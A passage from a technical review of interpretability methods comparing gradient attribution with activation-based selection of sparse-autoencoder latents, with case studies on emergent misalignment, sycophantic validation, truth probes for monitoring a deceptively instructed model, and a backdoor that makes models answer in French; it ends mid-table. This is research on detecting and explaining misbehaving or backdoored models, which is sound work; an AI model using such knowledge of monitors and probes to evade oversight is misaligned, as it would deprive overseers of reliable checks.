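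The attribution covers far more text than the behaviour does. If a response has 200 tokens and a confident phrase has four, an average of 0.56 extra phrases makes up about 1% of the response, and the other 99% also affects the concept shares. A model that imitates step-by-step examples will write procedural text, and procedural concepts will contribute to that text whether or not it ends with a disclaimer. Attributing only the tokens in the counted phrases would show more directly which concepts contribute to the behaviour. So would checking whether a concept's share changed more on the prompts where the behaviour changed more, since the ranking averages over all prompts.

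Normalising adds another ambiguity, because a concept's share can fall when only another concept's contribution has changed. Suppose two concepts each contribute 2 units to a response, so each has a share of 50%. If the examples raise the second concept's contribution to 6, the shares become 25% and 75%. The first concept contributes as much as before, but its share has fallen by 25 percentage points and it ties for the largest change. The decrease in "Public sector governance strategies" could have arisen this way. Normalising corrects for raw totals growing with the length of the response, but dividing each total by the number of tokens would also do this, without making one concept's score depend on the others.

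The ranking may also omit the relevant concepts. Ciaperoni and colleagues rank known concepts by how much they changed, and most of the concepts in the library are topics. Science accounts for 38% of the library and medicine for 8%, while labels for tone make up about 0.2%. If Steerling represents confidence mainly through discovered concepts or the residual, the ranking would show only side effects, such as a change in which parts of the body the answers mention.

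### Changing the concepts directly

Ciaperoni and colleagues do not report intervening on the concepts in either experiment, although they did patch activations between models in their fine-tuning study. Steerling makes intervening on concepts fairly simple. A researcher could keep the confident examples in the prompt, return the most-changed concepts to their earlier strengths, and count the confident phrases again. If the count fell more than it did after a similar change to random concepts with similar contributions, the most-changed concepts would be a plausible cause of the shift.

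The exact arithmetic applies to one token at a time, so it does not guarantee that an edit will succeed. Once a different token appears, the model computes new activations for the text that follows. When Madsen and colleagues added concept directions to the pre-trained model's activations, roughly a third of the concepts never became active in the concept module, however large the addition. Further training the model to respond to such edits raised the average presence of the intended concept in the text from 1.07 to 1.25 on a scale from 0 to 2, and the quality of the writing from 0.97 to 1.06. Naming the concept in the pre-trained model's prompt gave a lower score for presence, 0.91, but a much higher score for writing quality, 1.59.

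Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tried to correct medical errors by editing Steerling's concepts. Of 132 invented patient cases that required urgent action, the model had recognised 47 and missed 85. For each case, they selected 20 concepts associated with that type of hazard and replaced their strengths with fixed values. The best setting, which suppressed the concepts entirely, corrected 17 of the missed cases but caused the model to miss 25 that it had recognised. Suppressing random concepts corrected 26 and caused 29 new misses, and the difference was not statistically significant.

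These figures look much like noise. The model had recognised 36% of the hazards, and random answers at that rate would correct about 30 of the missed cases and break about 30 of the others. The edits disturbed the answers but showed no specific effect of the hazard concepts. This is a poor result for concept editing, but it doesn't test concept attribution, because Basu and colleagues chose the 20 concepts by how much their activations differed between recognised and missed cases, not by how much they contributed to the answers.

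## Which method finds the features that cause the behaviour

Basu and colleagues' failed edits leave open whether choosing concepts by their contributions would have worked better than choosing them by their activations. To find out, researchers would need to rank features both ways on the same model, then intervene on the features each ranking selects. Few studies have done this for a behaviour shift. Dupre la Tour and Mossing made the most direct comparison when they introduced their attribution method, and attribution performed better.

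### OpenAI's two case studies

One case study used the model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information. Dupre la Tour and Mossing selected the 100 latents with the largest attribution difference over 35 pairs of answers, and the 100 whose activation differed most between this model and a separate, aligned model.

They then steered with each latent on both lists. They subtracted the latent from the misaligned model to test whether its answers improved, and added it to the aligned model to test whether its answers got worse. GPT-5 graded the new answers, and steering with random latents showed how much change to expect by chance.

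More latents from the attribution list than from the activation list changed the rate of misalignment, both when subtracted and when added. The average change was also larger for the attribution list. The results are plotted without counts, so it is hard to say how large the advantage was.

The latents at the top of the attribution list also looked relevant. For each one, the researchers found the tokens whose output vectors were closest in direction to the latent. These included "outrage" for the top latent, "murdering" for the second, "fraudulent" for the fourth and "satan" for the fourteenth. Vetter and colleagues, by contrast, found that most of the latents with the largest activation differences in their models had no obvious connection to alignment.

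The other case study used 148 pairs of answers to examine the model that sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. Again, the attribution list had more latents that were effective, and a larger average effect, than the activation-based list.

### The provocative latent

The same latent had the largest attribution difference in both case studies, and it induced both behaviours more effectively than any other latent on either list. Adding it to the aligned models increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. The 53% must be in percentage points, since the model showed no misaligned behaviour before steering.

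Dupre la Tour and Mossing examined this latent in three ways. The logit lens gave tokens such as "screaming", "unacceptable", "revolt" and "evil". The web passages that activated it most were long political arguments, often emotionally charged. Text the model wrote under steering was aggressive and incendiary, according to GPT-5. The researchers named the latent "provocative".

Surprisingly, one latent can cause both hostility and excessive agreement. The two behaviours may share a mechanism, such as a general tendency towards extreme statements, which could produce either a violent suggestion or overblown praise for a user's theory. Alternatively, the latent may strongly affect many kinds of output, in which case it might also rank near the top for other behaviours. Repeating the analysis on an unrelated behaviour, such as answering in the wrong language, would help distinguish these explanations.

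### How fair the comparison was

The attribution ranking compared good and bad answers from one model, while the activation ranking compared two models. The attribution ranking therefore used graded examples of the behaviour that the steering test later measured, and some of its advantage may come from those examples rather than from its use of gradients.

Separating the two influences would require testing the combinations that the study left out. One could measure the difference in attribution between the two models, or the difference in activation between good and bad answers. The activation difference could be measured only on the answer tokens, because the prompt's activations are the same for both answers.

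The steering test also suits attribution, which estimates the effect of a change along the same direction that steering adds or subtracts. An activation difference doesn't estimate any effect on the output, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing call the result unsurprising. But the test isn't circular, because the steered model writes new answers for GPT-5 to grade, whereas the attributions concern the probabilities of answers that the model had already written.

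A different test might favour activation differences. A researcher could take the latents on each list, reset their activations in the misaligned model to their levels in the aligned model, and measure how much of the misbehaviour disappears. A latent with the same activation in both models would have no effect in this test, however strongly it can steer. This test comes closer to measuring what fine-tuning changed, while the steering test shows which latents can control the behaviour.

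The case studies used narrow fine-tuning, which may have favoured activation differences. Such training changes relatively few things, so a large change has a reasonable chance of being relevant. The researchers expect activation differences to find even fewer causes after broader training, but they did not test this.

### Why activation evidence can mislead

Attribution's advantage in these two cases has a more general explanation. Guo and colleagues concluded that a researcher generally cannot determine an intervention's effect from a record of the network's activations and outputs on ordinary prompts alone, even when the network responds smoothly.

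Ordinary prompts show how the output varies along the directions in which the activations vary. Steering may push the activations in a direction not covered by those prompts. Two networks could have identical activations and outputs on every recorded prompt and still respond to that push in opposite ways. Any score computed from these recordings, such as a correlation, a difference in averages or a regression weight, would be the same for both networks, so it cannot show how a given network would respond.

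The proof constructs such a pair of networks. Let F(h) be the output for an activation h, and let h₁ be one of the recorded activations. Choose a vector ζ at right angles to every difference between recorded activations, and define

G(h) = F(h) + ζ·(h − h₁).

The added term is zero on every recorded activation, so F and G are indistinguishable there. But if an intervention adds u to the activation, its effect under G differs from its effect under F by ζ·u. We can choose ζ to make this difference any number, unless u lies entirely within the directions the record covers.

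This is a realistic problem for small samples. Guo and colleagues divided their prompts into groups of at most 11, and the differences among 11 activations span at most ten dimensions of a space with thousands. Typically, almost all of a steering edit lay outside the directions the prompts covered. A larger sample covers more directions but does not help when two quantities always change together.

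The simplest example is a version of the earlier case of two latents that are always active together. Two activations, x₁ and x₂, always take the same value, so H = (X, X), and the output equals x₂. Regressing the output on x₁ gives a slope of exactly 1, which predicts that adding 1 to x₁ will raise the output by 1. The real effect is 0, and so is the gradient of the output with respect to x₁.

The theorem applies to scores from a single model, but activation differences between two models have a similar limit. They cannot be used to detect a change in the later layers, as latent C in the flattery example showed. A researcher with the network's weights can avoid this limit by computing gradients through those layers.

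### Three sources of error

To measure the problem, Guo and colleagues used a linear probe, which here is a regression that predicts the output from a latent's strength. Multiplying the fitted slope by the size of an edit gives the change that the probe predicts. They compared this with the attribution, which is the average of the edit multiplied by the gradient, and showed that

probe's prediction − attribution = curvature error + omitted-variable error − covariance.

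- Curvature error (their term is the Stein residual) arises when the slope of a line fitted across prompts differs from the average slope at each prompt. Suppose a latent has strength 0 on half the prompts and 2 on the rest, and the output jumps from 0 to 1 somewhere in between but is flat at both ends. The fitted slope is 0.5, while the gradient is 0 on every prompt. For a large edit the probe would be right in this case and the gradient wrong.
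- Omitted-variable error arises when other parts of the activation usually change along with the latent, but the intervention changes only the latent. The example with two identical activations is a pure case. It also arises when a researcher edits a latent at many tokens and the probe uses only one of them.
- The covariance is the one that arises in ablation when a latent's activation and gradient vary together, as described earlier. It is zero for steering, where the edit is always the same.

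These errors were large when Guo and colleagues tested GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B on eleven tasks, such as naming capitals, giving antonyms and adding numbers. They used the log-probability of the correct answer as the output. When they selected latents by the size of the probe's slope, that slope was typically 130 to 400 times the real effect of a small steering step, and it had the wrong sign for 21% to 50% of the latents. The attribution had the right sign for all 380 latents.

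A very small step is an easy test for a gradient, which by definition measures the effect of such a step. Ablating one latent at a time is a harder test. The gradient estimate had the right sign in 91% to 97% of the ablations that had an effect, compared with only 17% to 35% for the probe's prediction.

The 35% figure is below the 50% expected from guessing, partly because of how the researchers scored the probe. The probe used only the last token of the prompt, so it predicted no effect for any latent inactive there, and the researchers counted a prediction of zero as wrong. Averaging a latent's activation over all tokens almost eliminated these cases, but the predicted sign was still opposite to that of the attribution for 16% to 54% of the latents.

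### Choosing latents for new prompts

A researcher usually needs to choose good latents rather than predict their exact effects. Guo and colleagues give an example from Gemma 2 9B, which assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after the words "In Turkey, people commonly speak". They ranked latents with FDFI, a statistical method that measures how much each latent helps to predict the output while accounting for dependence between latents. Ablating the top-ranked latent barely raised the probability, to 0.353. Ablating the 23rd-ranked latent raised it to 0.403, although this edit was only a quarter as large. The gradient predicted both effects closely. Guo and colleagues selected this example with a rule that required attribution to do better, so it is only an illustration.

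For a systematic test, they applied each of six methods to part of the prompts to select up to ten latents per task. They then ablated each set on held-out prompts and measured the average change in the log-probability of the answer. The table shows how much larger the effect was for latents chosen by attribution than for those chosen by each other method. The units are standard deviations of the log-probability within a task, and the last column counts the combinations of model and task in which attribution had the larger effect.

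| Compared with | GPT-2 | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Attribution ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.40 | 0.37 | 2.03 | 0.19 | 28 of 28 |
| Rank test | 0.42 | 0.28 | 2.04 | 0.28 | 28 of 28 |
| Probe slope | 0.45 | 0.51 | 2.14 | 0.31 | 28 of 28 |
| Difference in average activation | 0.33 | −0.005 | 1.80 | 0.24 | 24 of 28 |
| FDFI | 0.29 | −0.21 | 1.38 | 0.21 | 23 of 28 |

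The difference in average activation is the method most like an activation difference between models. It compares a latent's average activation on the third of prompts where the correct answer was most likely with its average activation on the third where that answer was least likely. It performed best of the simple methods and matched attribution on Gemma 2 2B. FDFI did better than attribution on that model. Across all four models, attribution's advantage over FDFI was not statistically clear once the researchers accounted for the choice of tasks, because most of the advantage came from Gemma 2 9B.

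Attribution benefited from a design that selected only latents whose estimated effects on the answer had the same sign, so that the effects would add up. The other methods ignored sign, so their sets could include both latents that raised the probability and latents that lowered it. These effects would partly cancel when the researchers ablated the latents together. Some of attribution's advantage may therefore come from using the sign of each effect rather than from estimating its size more accurately.

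Guo and colleagues also tested how often each method ranked the most effective latent first among candidates that FDFI had already selected. When the steering step equalled the latent's highest recorded activation, attribution succeeded in 16 of 28 cases, FDFI in 3 and the probe's slope in 1. Random choice would succeed in about 3. Attribution's advantage mostly disappeared when the step was five times as large.

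### Latents that detect a concept and latents that produce it

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) reports that latents commonly respond to a concept without making the model express it, which is consistent with activation scores so often selecting ineffective latents. The paper distinguishes input features, which respond to particular words in the text, from output features, which make the model write particular words.

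They scored each latent for both roles. The logit lens gives the 20 tokens that a latent's direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the tokens activating the latent most strongly that also appear on this list. For the output score, the researchers gave the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and amplified the latent. They then looked at the token on the list that ranked highest among the model's predictions and calculated

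(1 − r/V) × p,

where r is the token's rank, V is the size of the vocabulary and p is the token's probability. The output score is the increase in this quantity when they amplify the latent.

Of 6,800 latents from two sizes of Gemma 2, few had both a high input score and a high output score. Latents in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and near-zero output scores, and latents in the last third showed the reverse. One latent in layer 8 is most active on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82. Steering with it at moderate strength did nothing useful, and at high strength the model wrote "school school school", as if continuing from "primary". A latent in layer 22 for "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

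A few latents scored highly on both measures, and steering with them often produced words that usually appear alongside the expected ones. For example, steering with a latent whose top token is "contact" made the model write repeatedly about "lenses".

Removing latents with low output scores made steering more successful. With the strictest filter, the average number of expected tokens in a short steered text rose from about 0.5 or 0.6 to between 1.1 and 1.4. That test favours the output score, because both use the same list of tokens. Arad and colleagues also used AxBench, where a language model grades steered answers for the concept, fluency and relevance to the instructions. Filtering raised their AxBench score from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another, which is 1.9 and 1.2 times as high. They describe the improvement as nearly threefold because they compare their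 filtered score with the one published in the AxBench paper, not with their own unfiltered score.

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compared the output score with another measure of a latent's effect, the change in the model's confidence in its tokens. Selecting latents by the change in confidence gave better steering in all three models tested. Choosing latents by their effects therefore has more support than using the output score in particular.

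The distinction is less helpful for the latents that matter in emergent misalignment. Studies of emergent misalignment generally use layers near the middle of the network, where Arad and colleagues found both scores to be low. Both scores also concern individual words, whereas a latent for sarcasm or villainy affects the character of a whole answer. A low output score is therefore weak evidence that such a latent does not cause the behaviour.

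Another problem is that a latent may produce other concepts besides its own. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences with known labels for voice, tense, sentiment and subject, and found the latent whose activation correlated best with each label. Judged by their activations, most of these latents tracked only one concept. The researchers then steered with each latent and divided its effect on the intended concept by the sum of its effects on unrelated concepts. The average ratio was between 0.25 and 0.84, depending on the model and the SAE, so on average the unintended effects together were larger than the intended one.

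### What a truth probe responds to

Similar problems arise with probes that developers might use to monitor a model. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that distinguishes true from false statements using the activations of Gemma 2 9B. They told the model to answer deceptively and recorded whether it called each statement true or false. They then ranked the SAE's latents by how closely each latent's direction matched the probe's, and separately by the average size of the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 of the top 100 latents appeared on both lists, although chance would give fewer than one.

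The researchers ablated 16 latents at a time and counted how often the model's answer changed. They also measured how much the probe's output changed relative to its original value.

| Latents ablated | Answers changed | Shift in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment with the probe and activation | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
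| Largest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The latents most aligned with the probe had three times as much effect on the probe as those high on both lists, but half as much on the model's answers. The difference in answers was smaller when Tiwari and colleagues made the lists from one half of the statements and tested them on the other half. In that test, latents high on both lists changed 12.2% of the answers, compared with 8.5% for the same number of latents aligned with the probe but without large gradients.

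In a test on 800 statements, 86 answers switched from "True" to "False" and only 4 switched the other way. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the changed answers were not more honest. The latents supported the answer "True" whether or not it was correct.

The poor result for the largest gradients may not count against attribution, because this ranking used the gradient alone, and ablating an inactive latent has no effect however large its gradient. Tiwari and colleagues did not test the product of gradient and activation, but the results of Shu and colleagues suggest that it would have done better. When they zeroed the single latent with the highest product, 80% of the model's answers still matched exactly, compared with 95% for the single most active latent. When they zeroed half of the active latents, 31% and 53% still matched.

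*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) compares steering a vision model by features' gradients alone with steering by the product of gradient and activation. With only the few most sensitive features, the gradient alone was slightly more effective and more selective. As the number of features grew, the product became increasingly selective relative to the gradient alone, which had picked many features that were largely absent from the image.

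### Testing SHAP

Some attribution methods do not use the language model's gradient. SHAP, a widely used one, divides a prediction among features by averaging what each feature adds when it joins different combinations of the others. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, applied SHAP to latents in GPT-2. They trained a classifier to predict from the latents whether a film review was positive, and used SHAP to explain the classifier's predictions. To test the explanations, they steered GPT-2 with each of 116 latents and measured the change in the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

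For a linear classifier, the SHAP scores had a correlation of 0.26 with the size of a latent's effect and essentially none with the effect's direction. The classifier's raw weights had a correlation of 0.41 with direction and no significant correlation with size. When the classifier was a small neural network, SHAP and two gradient-based methods had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another but at most 0.28 with the size of the real effects, so agreement among attribution methods is poor evidence that they are right.

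These results provide little evidence about the method that Dupre la Tour and Mossing use, because the attributions explain the classifier while the steering test measures the language model. A latent that helps a classifier recognise a positive review may have no effect on GPT-2's choice of the next word, as in the example with two identical activations. Attribution through GPT-2's own later layers would be a fairer test.

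Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested attribution against known activation differences. In 100 pairs of sentences, they either added a clause that expressed a sentiment or deleted the only word that did. They checked whether the attribution scores could pick out the latents whose activation had changed. Their measure is the probability that a changed latent gets a higher score than an unchanged one, so guessing gives 0.5. SHAP reached 0.79 for additions and 0.52 for deletions.

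They suggest that a deletion causes small changes in many latents, each too small to detect. A simpler explanation is that a latent that responded to the deleted word is inactive in the edited sentence, leaving little activation to credit. This matters for behaviour shifts because fine-tuning can weaken latents as well as strengthen them. In Vetter and colleagues' models, for example, latents for refusals and crisis response became less active. Comparing activations shows this directly. Mean ablation can also credit a weakened latent, but only if researchers compute its mean activation from data where it was still active.

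### Evidence in favour of activation-based selection

The most effective set of latents in Tiwari and colleagues' table came from a method that used no gradients from the language model. It selected the 16 latents that contributed most to the truth probe's output, based on each latent's alignment with the probe and its activation on the statements. Ablating these latents changed nearly as many answers as removing the probe's entire direction (18.1%). The method had the advantage of starting from a direction that influences the answers, which methods based on activation differences usually lack.

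Activation evidence is also more reliable when the SAE is well trained. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) takes latents that correlate with a known feature and tests each one by ablation and steering. In a poorly trained SAE, 17 of 22 matching latents had no causal effect, including some whose directions were almost identical to the feature's. In a well-trained SAE, only 2 of 22 had no effect.

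A dictionary built for comparing two models can reduce the shortlist to a few latents. Kassem and colleagues needed only three per model and selected them without using gradients. They did not compare their ranking with attribution, so their success shows that activation-based selection can be good enough for narrow fine-tuning, but not that it is better than attribution.

Activation scores can also reduce a very large set of latents to a testable number, as Ustaomeroglu and Qu did before their causal tests. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) recommends widening such a shortlist, because an SAE often splits one concept among several latents, and taking only those with the highest activation scores can miss others that steer about equally well. The paper finds these others by comparing each latent's direction with that of a probe for the concept.

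Features with high attributions also need a causal test. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines models with a backdoor that makes them answer in French. In layer 31 of an 8-billion-parameter model, three latents were among the top 20 by attribution on 92%, 92% and 68% of the prompts. But latents this late in the network can get high attributions because they help produce the French words after earlier layers have determined the language, so intervening on them may not control the backdoor.

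## Where gradient attribution gives wrong answers

Gradient attribution misses some important latents because it predicts the effect of a large change from the slope at a single point. Causal tests can't recover these latents if they were left off the shortlist.

### Saturation

Suppose a model is choosing between two next tokens, "yes" and "no". A latent with strength 6 adds 6 to the logit of "yes", and nothing else favours either token. The probability of "yes" is then 0.9975. Strengthening the latent can hardly raise this further, so the slope of the log-probability is only 0.0025 per unit. The first-order estimate of the effect of removing the latent is therefore 6 × 0.0025 = 0.015. Removing it would actually cut the probability to 0.5, which lowers the log-probability by 0.69, so the estimate is only about 2% of the true effect.

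Gradient attribution can give wrong answers under saturation, when the output is on a plateau and barely responds to small changes. Dupre la Tour and Mossing acknowledge that their formula works poorly in this case and name two possible refinements, but they use the plain version. Their paired completions give some protection because, where a bad and a good completion diverge, the probabilities of the two tokens add up to at most 1. At least one of them is therefore 0.5 or lower and still responds to changes. Plateaus can still remain inside the network.

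### How the baseline affects accuracy

The size of the error depends on the baseline. For the "yes" latent:

| Baseline strength | True fall in log-probability | Gradient estimate | Estimate as share of true fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 58% |
| 3 | 0.046 | 0.007 | 16% |
| 0 | 0.691 | 0.015 | 2% |

The true values differ because each row measures a different change, but the estimate also captures a smaller share of the true fall as the baseline moves further away.

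In real networks, the more accurate baseline can differ between models. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared attribution patching with actual patching of attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between tokens. For GPT-2, on a task that requires completing sentences with the right name, the median error was 4.9% when the replacement activations came from another prompt and 13.2% when they were zero. For Pythia-410M, the zero baseline had the lower error, 9.4% against 13.3%.

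The baseline can also change which components look important. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) cites earlier findings that different contrasting prompts for the same task lead to systematically different sets of components. Its method uses no contrasting prompt and instead ranks components using the gradient directions shared across paraphrases.

### Cancellation and redundancy

A latent can raise an output by one route through the network and lower it by another. If the two effects are 5.0 and −4.9, the total is 0.1. An estimate that is 10% too low on the positive route gives 4.5 − 4.9 = −0.4, which has the wrong sign and is four times the true size. Averaging over prompts can also hide effects. A latent that adds 1 to the score on half the prompts and subtracts 1 on the other half has an average effect of zero, even if the estimate for each prompt is accurate.

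Even an exact test, which removes a component and measures the effect, can mislead when components are redundant. If either of two latents is enough to cause a refusal, removing only one leaves the refusal in place, so both get a score near zero although removing both would end it. A complete account would need to test every combination of components, as Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) note in *Matryoshka attribution*. That takes 2ⁿ runs for n components, or about a thousand for ten latents and a million for twenty.

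### Curvature in the later layers

To find where the errors come from, Zhang and Wang expand the true effect one term further than attribution patching does. If M is the output score, a the activation and δ the change made by patching,

M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder.

The term ∇M·δ is the attribution-patching estimate. H contains the second derivatives of the score, so ½ δᵀHδ accounts for how the slope changes along δ. The remainder grows with the cube of the size of δ, so it is negligible when δ is small.

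Zhang and Wang compared local curvature, such as the bend in a neuron's activation function, with the curvature of the whole path from the neuron to the output. The whole-path curvature was 2 to 66 times as large across three model families, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates with local curvature produced errors above 750%, far worse than no correction. Most of the error therefore comes from how the rest of the network responds, and it can hardly be predicted by inspecting a component on its own.

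### A reliability score

The same expansion provides a warning that doesn't require patching. The reliability score divides the size of the omitted term by the size of the estimate:

|½ δᵀHδ| / |∇M·δ|.

A score near zero suggests that the estimate is sound, and a score near 1 means the correction is as large as the estimate itself. One of Zhang and Wang's examples is an attention head in GPT-2 that detects repeated names. Its true effect was 0.765, but attribution patching gave 0.174 and ranked it 27th instead of 7th. Adding the omitted term raised the estimate to 0.404, so the score is

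(0.404 − 0.174) / 0.174 = 1.32,

well above their suggested threshold of 0.3. The corrected estimate moved the head up to 12th. It also left 0.361 of the original error of 0.591, so the omitted term explained only about 39% of the error in this case.

On Pythia-410M, a score threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components and caught 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half. Only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large, compared with about 16% of all components. The score was much more accurate when Zhang and Wang excluded the quarter of components with the smallest effects, where a small absolute error can be a large relative one.

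### Correcting the estimate

The second-order correction adds ½ δᵀHδ to the estimate. Computing it takes another backward pass through the gradient calculation but does not require the full matrix H. For the "yes" latent, the correction raises the estimate only from 0.015 to 0.059, because a plateau has little curvature as well as little slope. Although the correction mostly fails here, the reliability score of 3 would correctly flag the latent.

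Taking several smaller steps is much more accurate. Zhang and Wang's multi-step version divides the change into K equal parts and recomputes the slope and curvature at the start of each. This reduces the bound on the remaining error by a factor of K². Five steps give 0.63 for the "yes" latent, close to the true 0.69.

Integrated gradients also follows the path from the activation to the baseline, but it averages the slope along the way and does not use curvature. For the "yes" latent, the slopes at strengths 5, 3 and 1 are 0.007, 0.047 and 0.269. Their average is 0.108, and multiplying by 6 gives 0.65.

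Zhang and Wang tested these methods on attention heads with three tasks: completing a sentence with the right name, choosing a later year, and recalling a fact. The table shows the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The correction used one or five steps, and integrated gradients used ten points.

| Task | Model | Uncorrected | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients |
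|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | GPT-2 | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Names | Pythia-410M | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Names | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Names | Gemma 2 2B | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Names | Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Years | GPT-2 | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Years | Pythia-410M | 35.7 | 25.6 | 21.5 | 24.6 |
| Years | Gemma 2 2B | 7.4 | 0.6 | not run | not run |
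| Years | Llama 3.1 8B | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 | not run |
| Facts | Pythia-410M | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |
| Facts | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 41.6 | 35.8 | 32.1 | 32.0 |
| Facts | Gemma 2 2B | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Facts | Llama 3.1 8B | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |
| Facts | Gemma 2 9B | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | not run |

On names, five steps removed 60% to 84% of the error in every model except Pythia-410M. On facts, they removed only 6% to 23%.

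The large errors that remain on facts are puzzling. If one head moves along the path and everything else stays fixed, integrated gradients must approach the exact patching effect as the number of points grows. Yet on facts it was still off by 64% for Pythia-410M. On names, that model's error rose from 17.3% to 18.5% when the number of points increased from 10 to 35. Curvature is unlikely to explain an error that finer steps do not reduce. The estimates and the reference measurements may not reflect quite the same change.

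The measured error also depends on which heads are included. Over all heads, the median error was only 4% to 7% before correction, and a single step cut it by 72% to 90%. But attribution patching is much less accurate for the few heads that matter most, which are the ones researchers usually want to find.

Researchers also use the name "integrated gradients" for several different calculations on internal units. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) points out that these may not have the properties that justified the original method. One common version moves all the components along the path together, which takes much less compute but mixes each component's effect with its interactions with the others.

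### Why strong steering breaks the approximation

Steering often starts from a latent that is inactive. At strength 0, the slope for "yes" is 0.5, so the first-order formula predicts that adding 6 units will raise the log-probability by 3. The real increase is 0.69, because the probability can't exceed 1. For 20 units, the formula predicts an increase of 10, but the real increase is still 0.69. The one-step correction subtracts 4.5 from the prediction for 6 units, which wrongly turns the predicted increase into a fall of 1.5. Pythia-410M's error on names rose from 22.3% to 47.5%, probably because the changes in its activations were also too large for a single-step expansion.

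The gradient estimate grows in proportion to the steering strength, while its leading error term grows with the square of the strength. Doubling the strength therefore roughly doubles the relative error, until higher-order terms take over. Normalisation layers add to the problem by rescaling each activation to a standard size. Once the steering direction dominates the activation, adding more of it mainly shrinks the other components.

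This helps explain why attribution lost most of its advantage in Guo and colleagues' test when the steering step was five times a latent's highest recorded activation. It also complicates using steering to check attribution, because steering a latent at high strength may fail when the network has left its normal range, even if the attribution was right about the latent's effect on the original completion.

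### Relevance propagation

Relevance propagation changes how the gradient passes through particular parts of the network. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) applies this to patching. It multiplies the same activation difference by a modified gradient, which treats attention weights, the scale factor in normalisation layers and part of each activation function as constants. The model's ordinary computation does not change.

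The activation function GELU shows why relevance propagation can help. GELU multiplies its input x by Φ(x), the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. At x = −0.75, the output is −0.17 and the slope is almost zero, so an ordinary gradient gives the neuron almost no credit, even though setting x to zero would raise the output by 0.17. Relevance propagation treats Φ(x), here 0.227, as a constant slope. Multiplying this by the change in x, 0.75, gives the correct 0.17. The match is exact only for this one function and a baseline of zero.

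Jafari and colleagues compared ordinary attribution patching and relevance propagation with actual patching on 100 pairs of prompts from the names task, in eight models. For the outputs of GPT-2 Large's MLP layers (the blocks that contain its neurons), the correlation with the true effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for relevance propagation. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs. Relevance propagation needs a separate rule for each type of layer, so applying it to a new architecture takes some work.

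Relevance propagation and integrated gradients often select the same components. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), the two methods had 44 of their top 50 neurons in common for a grammar task in Pythia-1B. They depart from the ordinary gradient in different ways, so they are less likely to produce the same errors.

### Two robot models with opposite results

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, used attribution patching on two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. They altered the instructions, for example by replacing a word with a synonym, reversing a direction such as "left", or deleting the text. They then estimated how much each layer of the module that generates movements contributed to the change in the predicted movement, and checked the estimates for some layers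 with actual patching.

The estimates had a correlation of 0.946 with the measured effects for GR00T N1.7, but only 0.089 for π0.5, which is not distinguishable from zero. The worst failures in π0.5 came from reversed directions. In four layers, the estimates were close to zero or slightly positive, while the measured effects were strongly negative. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest a threshold or saturation effect. However, excluding the reversed directions raised the correlation only to 0.097, so they do not fully explain the low correlation.

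The two models differ in several ways, including how language reaches the movement module, and the study doesn't show which difference matters. A good result on one model is therefore weak evidence about another, so researchers should check some estimates against real interventions in each new model.

### Exact tests on a shortlist

Running the real intervention on the components with the largest estimates removes their approximation error. This identifies components wrongly ranked as important, but it doesn't recover important components left off the shortlist. For example, a shortlist of 20 would exclude the GPT-2 head that attribution patching ranked 27th. Adding components with high reliability scores, or some chosen at random, would make the search less dependent on the original ranking.

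Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use some of the exact tests to correct the estimates they do not test. Their method, Guided-AP, works as follows for the 14,336 neurons in a layer of Gemma 2 9B:

1. Estimate every neuron's effect with attribution patching.
2. Patch 64 neurons, drawn evenly from across the range of estimates, and record the error of each estimate.
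3. Patch the 192 remaining neurons with the largest estimates.
4. Add the median error from step 2 to the estimates for all the neurons not yet patched.

This works when many errors have the same sign. The table gives the total error as a percentage of the total size of the true effects. The second-order correction used five steps and integrated gradients used eight points, both on 256 neurons per layer. The plain shortlist received as much computing time as Guided-AP.

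| Method | Names | Facts | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching alone | 1.47 | 1.83 | 1.40 |
| Exact tests on the largest estimates | 1.29 | 1.73 | 0.91 |
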